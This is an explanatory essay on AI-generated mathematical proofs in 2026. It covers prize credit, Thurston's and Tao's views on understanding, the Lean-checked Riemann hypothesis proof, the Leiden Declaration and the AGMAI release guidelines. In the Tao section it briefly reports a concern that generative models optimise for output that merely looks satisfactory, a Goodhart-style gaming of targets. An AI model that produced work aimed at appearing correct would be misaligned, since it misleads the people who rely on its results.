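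The rules allow a prize for one person or for several "solvers of a Problem or their heirs". Companies and AI models don't have heirs, so the drafters evidently had people in mind. That makes Alpöge the obvious candidate, but the strength of his claim depends on what he did. The companion paper credited the unit distance theorem to OpenAI's model and not to Lijie Chen, who used the model. By that standard, Alpöge would need to have contributed mathematical ideas or guidance, not just access to a powerful model and a good choice of problem.

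The institute can also share a prize with people whose earlier published insights were crucial, or name them in the citation. It has awarded only one Millennium prize so far, to Grigori Perelman for proving the Poincaré conjecture. He turned down the million dollars in 2010, partly because he thought that Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had built on, deserved as much credit. For Navier–Stokes, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa clearly fit the rule on earlier insights. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim that prize, but the two could still receive it, because the institute chooses winners without taking applications.

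The rules make no similar provision for people who explain a proof afterwards. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute predicted an arduous journey from Alpöge's announcement to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". Mathematicians who make that journey will do much of the work needed for general acceptance. There is a precedent for leaving them out, since several teams wrote detailed accounts of Perelman's proof but the institute offered the prize to him alone. But Perelman understood his own proof. If nobody yet understands Claude's, the people who explain it will have a much better case for a share than those teams had.

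The institute conceded in December that its rules predate today's tools, but said that the principles behind them remain valid. The rules also allow it to withhold a prize if it can't settle who deserves the credit. It can then reconsider only after new information emerges and another two years pass.

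## Will people still understand mathematics?

People explained several of the AI proofs of 2026 within days or weeks, but in early December they were still working out why the most famous one, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, works. Terence Tao had warned at the July congress that a case like this was very close. The fear that theorems will multiply while fewer people understand them is older than AI. The best-known example is a field that mathematicians left in the 1970s because of one mathematician's work.

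### How William Thurston emptied a field

William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, started out studying foliations, which divide a space into thin layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that determines which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the area. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and graduate students stopped studying it.

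In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston says mathematicians left the study of foliations even though plenty of interesting questions remained. He gives two reasons. His papers relied on background that few readers had, so newcomers found the main proofs hard to learn. He had also left others little to gain, because mathematicians need theorems of their own to get credit. He had thought people wanted answers, but came to believe that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding".

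When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed notes on his way of thinking to about 1,200 people and was slow to publish proofs of theorems he already knew how to prove. This left room for other people to find proofs and get credit for them, and the subject thrived. He felt he had avoided the two worst outcomes, which were keeping his discoveries to himself and presenting "an unassailable and hard-to-learn theory with no practitioners to keep it alive".

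Thurston concluded that a mathematician's job is to help people understand mathematics, and that theorems are only part of this. He gave the example of the four-colour theorem: four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness.

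Thurston also pointed out that people understand the same idea in many different ways. A derivative, for example, can be the slope of a curve, a speed or the best straight-line approximation. He warned that these differences start to disappear when people translate ideas into precise formal definitions. A proof in Lean consists entirely of such definitions and the steps between them.

Thurston wrote the essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn. They had criticised mathematicians who announce results without complete published proofs, and had used him as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote the essay often forget he was defending his own work. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that he had steered the discussion away from "truth in advertising" and the need for a written proof. AI and Lean can now, at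 least in principle, supply the complete proofs that Jaffe and Quinn demanded, but not the understanding that Thurston wanted.

Understanding AI suggests that AI could do to much of mathematics what Thurston did to foliations. Its claim that the subfield died is exaggerated, since Thurston wrote that a few people stayed and that parts of the theory were still thriving. His explanation is also based only on his memory of a single field. But it is plausible that rapid progress can drive people away in the way he described, and the early-career mathematicians who dropped projects in 2026 for fear that AI would finish the work first reacted similarly.

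### Tao on the aims of mathematics

In his lecture at the congress, Tao asked the audience to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, whether or not they believed or liked it. He then asked what mathematicians are trying to achieve. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), the essay based on the lecture, lists aims such as solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training students and creating works of lasting beauty.

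Tao argues that these aims used to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique in the process. Other researchers adopted it, students learned it, and textbooks eventually explained it. Mathematicians could therefore concentrate on solving problems and expect progress on the other aims to follow.

This stops working if AI becomes far better at solving problems than at everything else. Tao cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He thinks AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative models optimise for output that looks satisfactory, and AI companies have a financial incentive to produce achievements they can advertise.

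To show what might get lost, Tao divides problem-solving into five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians absorb and accept it.
5. The result becomes part of the standard theory that students learn.

AI has sped up the first two stages most. In the last stage, mathematicians find the right proof of a result, often not the first one, and connect it to neighbouring results. Tao considers this stage the most valuable and the hardest for AI to speed up. Today's AI models learned their mathematics from the products of this slow work. If the early stages run much faster than the later ones, Tao expects "proof indigestion", with a backlog building up at every stage.

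Tao finds AI's record at explaining proofs "decidedly mixed". AI's spelling and formatting are almost perfect but, as the First Proof referees also found, it rushes the parts that matter most. He also worries that AI writing could become too smooth. Human authors leave traces of their difficulties, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. As a young man, Tao scribbled frustrated notes on a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain. Struggling through Bourgain's papers taught him how Bourgain thought.

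That story is not a good reason to write badly, because Tao was an exceptional student. Less determined readers may have given up on Bourgain's work, as they did on Thurston's foliation papers. Most people would probably learn more from a clear explanation that also pointed out the hard parts.

Thurston's experience also complicates Tao's account of the history. In foliations, the aims stopped advancing together half a century ago, when Thurston solved problems faster than others could learn from his solutions. The aims had probably advanced together partly because proofs were usually slow to find. This supports Tao's concern about AI, since finding proofs even faster could have the same effect in many fields at once.

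In September 2026, Tao also warned that good problems were disappearing faster than new ones were replacing them. This matters because a good problem can be worth more than its answer. On a panel at the congress, recorded as Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. He said the theorem has no practical consequences, but trying to prove it led mathematicians to discover that unique factorisation can fail in larger number systems. The theory they built in response is now an essential part of the unit distance proof.

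If a machine had settled Fermat's question at the start, people might have had much less reason to develop that theory. Mathematicians can always invent more questions, and AI's answers raise some too, such as the true exponent in the unit distance problem, which is still unknown. But a new question lacks the century of failed attempts that would show it is hard and connected to other mathematics.

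### Gowers's forgotten literature and Litt's library

Two blog posts quoted by Understanding AI reach very different conclusions about a world full of AI proofs. Timothy Gowers fears that the mathematical literature could grow enormously with "no corresponding community of human experts" who share an understanding of it. Almost all of mathematics would then be like the areas people have more or less forgotten, which survive only in old papers that nobody reads.

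Thurston would hardly have considered this mathematics. He wrote in 2010 that "mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians", as quoted in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019).

Daniel Litt's post, *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, takes its title from a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library that contains every possible book, almost all of them gibberish. Litt imagines a better library, with a proof of every theorem and "excellent guides" who can take a visitor to any answer and explain it. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would immediately start asking how to prove the Riemann hypothesis and their own favourite conjectures. He expects that after finding a proof, they would keep working until they understood it.

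Gowers and Litt could both be right, because Litt describes what trained mathematicians would do on entering the library, while Gowers worries about whether there will still be a community of them. They differ mainly in two assumptions.

One question is whether AI explains mathematics well. Without the guides, Litt's visitors would face shelves of correct but unreadable proofs, which is close to what Gowers fears. Tao's verdict on AI writing suggests that the guides are not yet excellent. But several mathematicians in Philadelphia were already using AI to get oriented in unfamiliar subjects. Steven Strogatz, who co-hosted the panel, thought it obvious that AI would eventually explain mathematics better than Martin Gardner, the celebrated popular writer.

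But however well AI explains mathematics, people still have to learn it themselves. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told the panel that he expects the wisest students to learn faster with AI. He worries that many others will think they understand something when they don't. Kontorovich already sees test scores splitting between students who use AI to clear up their confusion and those who have it do their homework.

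The second assumption is that people will still have the time, money and desire to learn. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study told the panel that he met people in graduate school who were much better at mathematics than he was, and was happy to study it anyway. He takes this as a sign that people would keep doing mathematics even if AI surpassed them. His example is inspiring but not very typical, since he later won a Fields Medal. Most of the graduate students and postdocs in the autumn survey had become less motivated.

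Litt's thought experiment about the library makes a strong case that mathematicians would have plenty left to do, but it gives no reason to expect universities to keep paying them to do it. Litt himself raised the problem of who would pay them in his August talk.

### The proofs that people understood quickly

The unit distance proof is the best evidence against Gowers's picture, because within weeks people had simplified it, improved it and reused its ideas on the sum-product problem. Kontorovich hopes this is the start of a golden age in which people learn "all kinds of amazing mathematics" from AI.

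The proof went through Tao's first four stages in that time. But conditions were unusually favourable, because the argument was short, the problem was famous and OpenAI had recruited expert readers in advance.

Experts may take much longer to check proofs of less famous problems. According to Tao, websites that collect open problems, such as Bloom's, already have dozens of AI-generated submissions. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number, no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them.

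Fame also helped with the July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Akhil Mathew had complained that nobody could explain why it worked. But Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample on 21 July, two days after the announcement, and *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites it.

The 199-page zeta function paper in OpenAI's October release proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked the proof, "unlike other recent AI proofs", and that one mathematician had called the implications "staggering".

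| AI result | Length | How soon people explained it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian counterexample | 216 characters | 2 days |
| Unit distance proof | 18 pages | About 11 days |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | 199 pages | At most 13 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean | Still in progress after two weeks |

The times are only a rough guide, because a blog post, a rewritten proof and an expert's reading involve different amounts of understanding. All four results were also important enough to attract leading mathematicians. These cases suggest that people can keep up with a few outstanding AI proofs of ordinary length, but they don't show whether people can keep up with hundreds at once or with a single enormous one.

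### How well do people understand the Riemann proof?

The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any limit. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 78,628. Riemann discovered that the formula's error depends on where his zeta function equals zero. He guessed that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. If he was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit.

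On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude, but only as Lean code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the proof's 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written.

Volunteers checked the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

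Computers checked every detail of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis before experts had absorbed its ideas, which reversed the usual order. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Thurston recalled that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details.

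Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he has admitted having little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. In his August essay, Tao proposed that authors should not publish a result if they can't give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if it had been formally checked. The Clay Mathematics Institute has taken a similar position on its prize.

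The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They want to define a proof as something people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. The Lean code clearly fails this test, but "empty" is too harsh. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they can now drop that condition. Even Thurston accepted that people sometimes want a reliable result to quote without learning its proof. The unit distance proof also shows that AI proofs can give people insight.

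#### The idea behind the proof

People know something about how the argument works. Alpöge describes it as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a similar hypothesis about equations in finite number systems. To show that such an equation doesn't have too many solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 100, it has at most 100 zeros, so the equation has at most 100 solutions. He lowered this limit by making each zero count more than once, as the zero of (x − 3)² at x = 3 counts twice. If every solution counts twice, there can be at most 50.

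Repeated zeros are hard to imitate for the prime numbers because mathematicians detect such zeros with derivatives, and there is no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number. According to Alpöge, Claude solved this by chaining together a huge number of copies of a known construction called a theta lift, with each copy standing in for an extra repetition.

This outline tells an expert where to start, but it is far from an explanation. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Few people could know all of that work well.

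Most of the proof's ingredients are familiar, which may help readers. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao expected in March that a problem like this would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas, and that he said in October that AI still could not make progress on it. As far as mathematicians can tell, Zador adds, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to a chess computer's brute-force search. If the comparison is right, people may learn less from the proof than they hoped, but it is too early to say because nobody knows what will remain after people simplify it.

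#### Making it shorter

Mathematicians will probably simplify the proof a great deal. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first claimed a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real length was about 60,000. "I bet most is unnecessary in the end," he wrote.

Landymore compares this with another mathematician's attempt at the hypothesis, which is less than 1,000 pages long. The comparison is unfair to Claude because the shorter draft may not work. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

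A readable account of Claude's argument had already appeared by the end of November. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) gives a full proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It proves a broader version of the Riemann Hypothesis, which covers a family of functions related to the zeta function. The proof follows Sernau's shorter arrangement of Alpöge's construction and relies only on results in the existing literature, without referring to the Lean code.

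If Liu's account is correct, people took less than two weeks to turn millions of lines of code into a paper that specialists can study. Scott Aaronson had written that distilling the ideas would take years. But it is unclear how many experts have checked the paper, and the Lean certificate doesn't cover it because Liu's text is separate from the code. A complete written proof can also be very hard to learn from, as Thurston's readers found.

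Many people want to learn. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They behaved much like the visitors to Litt's library, who asked about the Riemann hypothesis first. Few of the other theorems that AI proved that autumn could have drawn as many people.

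## What did mathematicians ask of AI companies and of each other?

Mathematicians asked AI companies to publish results in a form that people can check, cite and learn from. Some also asked the companies to stop trying unreleased models on open problems. By early December 2026, OpenAI had partly met the first request and turned down the second. Mathematicians asked each other mainly to be open about how they use AI and to take full responsibility for their papers.

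### Who can use the strongest models?

In May, nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that found the unit distance proof, though the proof itself is public. Rodrigo Ochigame thought this was typical of how AI companies announce results. "We get a flashy promotional video," he said in a press report that the blog New Savanna (2026) reposted, while the model stays "unavailable to anyone outside the company".

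Other teams later reached similar constructions with other companies' models, but they could not rerun OpenAI's test and had to rely on the company's account of how often its model succeeds.

Private models also give companies a head start on problems that other people are working on. After the Navier–Stokes dispute, Сизов (2026) warns in *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* that a company that sees a promising route to a proof can spend tens of millions of dollars to complete it before the researchers who found the route. Mathematicians would then have good reason to keep their ideas secret.

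OpenAI responded mainly by offering 100,000 academic researchers free access to its most advanced released models on 29 July, a few days after the prize winners' press conference in Philadelphia. According to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026), each successful applicant would get about a year of the $200-a-month plan and could invite four collaborators. The company wrote in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) that the benefits of AI "should not be concentrated in a few companies and well-resourced labs".

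By 10 August, OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, each for up to five places, and decided to fill the 10,000 places in the first round by lottery. If every applicant wanted all five places, fewer than one application in six would succeed.

In November OpenAI raised the overall target to 200,000 researchers, but the new grants are smaller. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, they cover the recipient and up to two collaborators and provide ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan. By default, OpenAI does not train its models on data that researchers share through the programme. This partly addresses the fear Tristan Buckmaster raised in September that a company might learn from its users' unpublished drafts.

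The programme could help the many students and postdocs who pay for AI themselves. But it covers only models that OpenAI has released, so it doesn't reduce the company's head start.

### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had started drafting a common response months before the unit distance proof. In September 2025, about 60 people from 10 countries met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden for a conference on the mechanisation of mathematical research. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology then convened a smaller working group of 16 researchers from 15 universities, according to Leiden University (2026). After eight months, the group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June, thirteen days after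 OpenAI's announcement.

The group found the text difficult to draft. Michael Harris of Columbia University, a member, wrote on his blog Silicon Reckoner that the authors' relations to AI were "extremely varied". Ochigame, another member, told Scientific American that he had perhaps never seen "so much debate for such a short text", which is 11 pages long. The text leaves the use of AI to each mathematician, neither encouraging nor forbidding it, and focuses on five values that the group wants to preserve and a matching threat to each.

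| Value | Threat |
| --- | --- |
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | AI writes plausible but wrong arguments faster than referees can deal with them |
| Named people take credit and responsibility for results | AI models reuse published ideas without citing them, and companies train on work without permission |
| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | People who lack access to AI, or refuse to use it, lose out in hiring and funding |
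| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards | Companies announce results in press releases before experts can evaluate them |
| Mathematicians build understanding and choose their own questions | Research shifts towards problems that suit AI |

The third pair is a loose match, because the threat is about fairness and the value is about openness. The unit distance proof is consistent with this value, since readers need to know a great deal of number theory to follow it but don't need access to OpenAI's model. The fourth threat also applies to the proof only in part. OpenAI used the proof for publicity, but published a full paper and the experts' companion paper on the same day.

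The working group explains the fifth threat by describing why companies want mathematics. Because computers can check formal proofs, companies can generate and check vast numbers of problems and use the results as feedback to train their models. They hope the skills a model learns this way will carry over to general reasoning. The group objects that companies sell some of these general-purpose models for uses such as warfare and mass surveillance, which many mathematicians never expected their work to support.

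A company with these aims has reason to prefer precisely stated questions whose answers a machine can check. Harris raised a related concern in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), where he worried that industry publicity gives people a distorted picture of a subject whose main goal is human understanding. There is little evidence so far that companies have changed what universities fund. But some young mathematicians were already dropping projects that autumn because they expected AI to finish first, so the companies' choice of problems had begun to affect what other people worked on.

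#### What the declaration recommends

The group's longest list has 11 recommendations for individual mathematicians. It wants them to disclose their use of AI in a special section of each paper, trace and credit the sources of ideas, and never list a machine as an author. It also asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-commercial tool would do the job, even if it takes longer, and to withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

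The eight recommendations for mathematical organisations and non-profit funders would shift more power away from companies. They include supporting research laboratories for automated mathematics that are financially independent of industry, providing lawyers for mathematicians who negotiate with companies, and insisting on peer-reviewed publication. The group also advises policymakers, "Don't believe the hype," and asks them for public computing facilities, regulation of the AI industry and stronger legal protection for authors.

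The section on companies has no such list. At the end of it, the group asks that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet the standards in the rest of the declaration, and that people who work on them be free to speak openly about company policy. The group admits that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions, which is probably why it asks so little of companies directly.

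The declaration opposes training on work without consent, but it recommends that mathematical societies, rather than AI companies, act on this by drawing up licences that let authors opt out. Press coverage gave a different impression. In the headline of The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration*, mathematicians tell AI companies to stop using their work without permission.

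#### Which recommendations could someone check?

Readers could use public documents to check whether several of these recommendations are being followed. They could see whether a paper has a section on AI tools and only human authors, whether a publishing contract lets authors opt out of AI training, and whether a government funds public computing facilities.

Passing such a check can mean little, though. A paper with no disclosure might come from someone who used no AI or from someone who hid it. An opt-out clause is easy to find, but only the company knows whether it trained on the paper anyway. Other recommendations, such as considering tools carefully or staying informed, depend on private judgement, and it is hard to say what would count as breaking them.

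The declaration is therefore more useful as a basis for more detailed rules than as a set of rules itself. The group seems to have intended this, because it encourages professional organisations to add provisions and expects the form of disclosure to change. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes a supporter who did not expect every colleague to agree with every sentence.

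### How mathematical societies responded

The International Mathematical Union, which runs the congress and oversees the Fields Medals, endorsed the declaration. Ulrike Tillmann, its vice president, wrote that AI opens "new and exciting opportunities" but that human judgement must guide research. The Edinburgh Mathematical Society (2026) called the declaration timely and important, and the London Mathematical Society publicised it on the day it came out.

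More than 130 people had signed the declaration by the time of publication, and its website later listed more than 2,600 signatories, including the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. Kevin Buzzard, who is enthusiastic about both AI and Lean, called the declaration a "well-thought-through response" in *Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches*. He added that mathematicians should find it striking that technology companies are suddenly interested in their work.

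It is unclear whether the union took any further step as an organisation at the July congress or afterwards. Two days after OpenAI announced a later proof, on Navier–Stokes, the European Mathematical Society published its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), which called the result a milestone and raised questions about authorship, credit and open access to research tools.

In September, 25 Fields medallists took a sharper tone in an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week. According to Сизов, they complained that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, identify the new ideas and cite earlier work. They feared that AI's ideas would never be fully realized unless mathematicians developed them and passed them on.

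Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind, predicted that these objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. One example is the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is spread over thousands of pages and several decades and which no single mathematician can fully absorb.

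The example supports Nguyen's point about length and difficulty, but the people who wrote those thousands of pages generally understood their own part. When an AI model writes a proof, there may be nobody who understands any part of it. Nguyen answers that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret such a proof. The medallists were, in effect, asking for time and recognition for the mathematicians who do this work.

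### An advisory group writes a checklist

OpenAI responded to the medallists' letter by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians chose to set up an independent body instead and invited others to join. The resulting Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, has nine members, including Tillmann, Timothy Gowers, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. Gowers had published *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) four days before OpenAI announced the group on 21 September.

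Many people suspected that the group was a front for OpenAI. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, calls this misinformation and writes that the members receive no money and that nobody else takes part in their discussions. They have agreed to keep confidential information secret but have accepted no other limits on what they say in public. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical support.

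OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results. It asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. The members write that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations, which may mean fewer than half.

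In the document, AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. It then accepts that companies will probably continue, and explains how to release the results. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. If nobody fully understands the proof, AGMAI holds the company responsible for making sure that people come to understand it, and wants the company to help pay for that work without directing it.

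These requests are much easier to check than those in the Leiden Declaration. For each result, the group wants the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. For large releases, it also wants to know how the company chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. Wood and Terence Tao had been asking for this information.

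### The Association for Human Mathematics and Scott Aaronson

OpenAI released its 372 results a week later, on 6 October, and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release the next day in a statement on its page *Statements* (2026). It called the publication of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and not of scholarship, rejected the claim that the release advances mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post, *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026).

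This goes much further than the Leiden Declaration, which accepts collaboration with companies under certain conditions. The association argues that OpenAI ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice, because the group had begun by asking companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. The association is right about that request, but AGMAI also wanted companies that already have significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. Its advice therefore counts against how OpenAI obtained the results, but not against publishing them.

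The dates on the papers suggest that OpenAI kept working after it received the advice. Of five papers that Aaronson links to, four have dates between 23 and 25 September in their file names, and the fifth is dated 5 October. That could be the date of the write-up rather than the discovery.

Aaronson replied to the association on 9 October in an update to his blog post on the release. He describes the position he opposes as a demand that nobody "spoil our fun" by using AI to solve open problems. He objects that its supporters have not explained why holding back would benefit the public, as opposed to mathematicians' careers. He also argues that anyone is entitled to solve mathematical problems, even "a hated corporation", and that nobody could enforce such a rule once everyone with a subscription can use AI with similar abilities.

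The first objection is a fair criticism of the statement as written, which appeals to norms that keep mathematics trustworthy and in the public interest but doesn't explain how publishing the proofs harms the public. Still, Aaronson's summary makes the association sound more selfish than its own words do. Those words are about human understanding and corporate power.

The second objection persuasively defends anyone's right to try a problem, but it does not answer the complaint about access, because only the company can use its strongest model. The third is convincing about the long run, since by October a publicly available model could already solve most of First Proof's new problems. In the short run, though, a pause would need agreement only from the few companies with stronger, unreleased models.

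Aaronson's own post contains some of the best evidence for the association's side. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to many hard problems. OpenAI's release included a proof. She found some of it fascinating, but told him the paper was so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". Its main claims were scattered all over the paper, so she got them from Astra, one of OpenAI's models. Critics of corporate power fear this kind of dependence, where a specialist uses a company's product to understand the company's proof.

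Two weeks after the association called for mathematicians to leave OpenAI, a summit at Harvard recommended close cooperation with industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and companies. They want lasting partnerships with industry that are "guided by the mathematics community" and put people, especially trainees, first. They also ask universities to reward more kinds of work and suggest hiring changes that departments could make immediately. They admit the changes may mean extra work for faculty for a while.

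### Which requests had the companies met by December?

The table compares OpenAI's behaviour with AGMAI's list of what mathematicians asked for. It mostly covers the October release, which OpenAI describes in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| Request | OpenAI's response | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Says that continued testing is important | No |
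| Cite related work and write clearly | Promises better papers in future releases | Not yet |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and is exploring alternatives | Not yet |
| Publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost | Prompts and summaries of the reasoning for ten proofs, plus estimates of computing time | Partly |
| Write proofs in Lean as far as possible | Lean proofs for 42% of papers at first, with more promised | Partly |
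| Report failures | Number of problems attempted, about 4,000 | Partly |
| Fund human understanding through existing non-profits | $5 million towards a joint effort, and a promise of workshops | Largely |

On 15 October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a non-profit that funds mathematics and science, committed $15 million in cash and resources to help mathematicians evaluate AI's results, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The headline of Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) linked the pledge to the criticism. OpenAI's $5 million is a useful sum for a field that needs little equipment, but the company may have spent about as much on the Navier–Stokes proof alone.

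OpenAI changed its approach again on 26 October, when it released three more results in mathematics, computer science and physics. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into understanding. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", organising groups to study the results, and let them advise on how to release each one. This is close to AGMAI's view that mathematicians should direct that work themselves. But OpenAI was still announcing results from its internal research, so it had not accepted AGMAI's opening request.

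OpenAI also said on 6 October that it was working to release the model behind that month's results. It is unclear whether any model OpenAI has released since is the same one.

AGMAI addresses its advice to every AI company whose models affect mathematics. Anthropic's record is mixed too. It helped fund the October effort, but a month later Levent Alpöge used one of its unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. His Lean proof met the request for formal checking better than most of OpenAI's papers, but he did not publish a readable paper with it.
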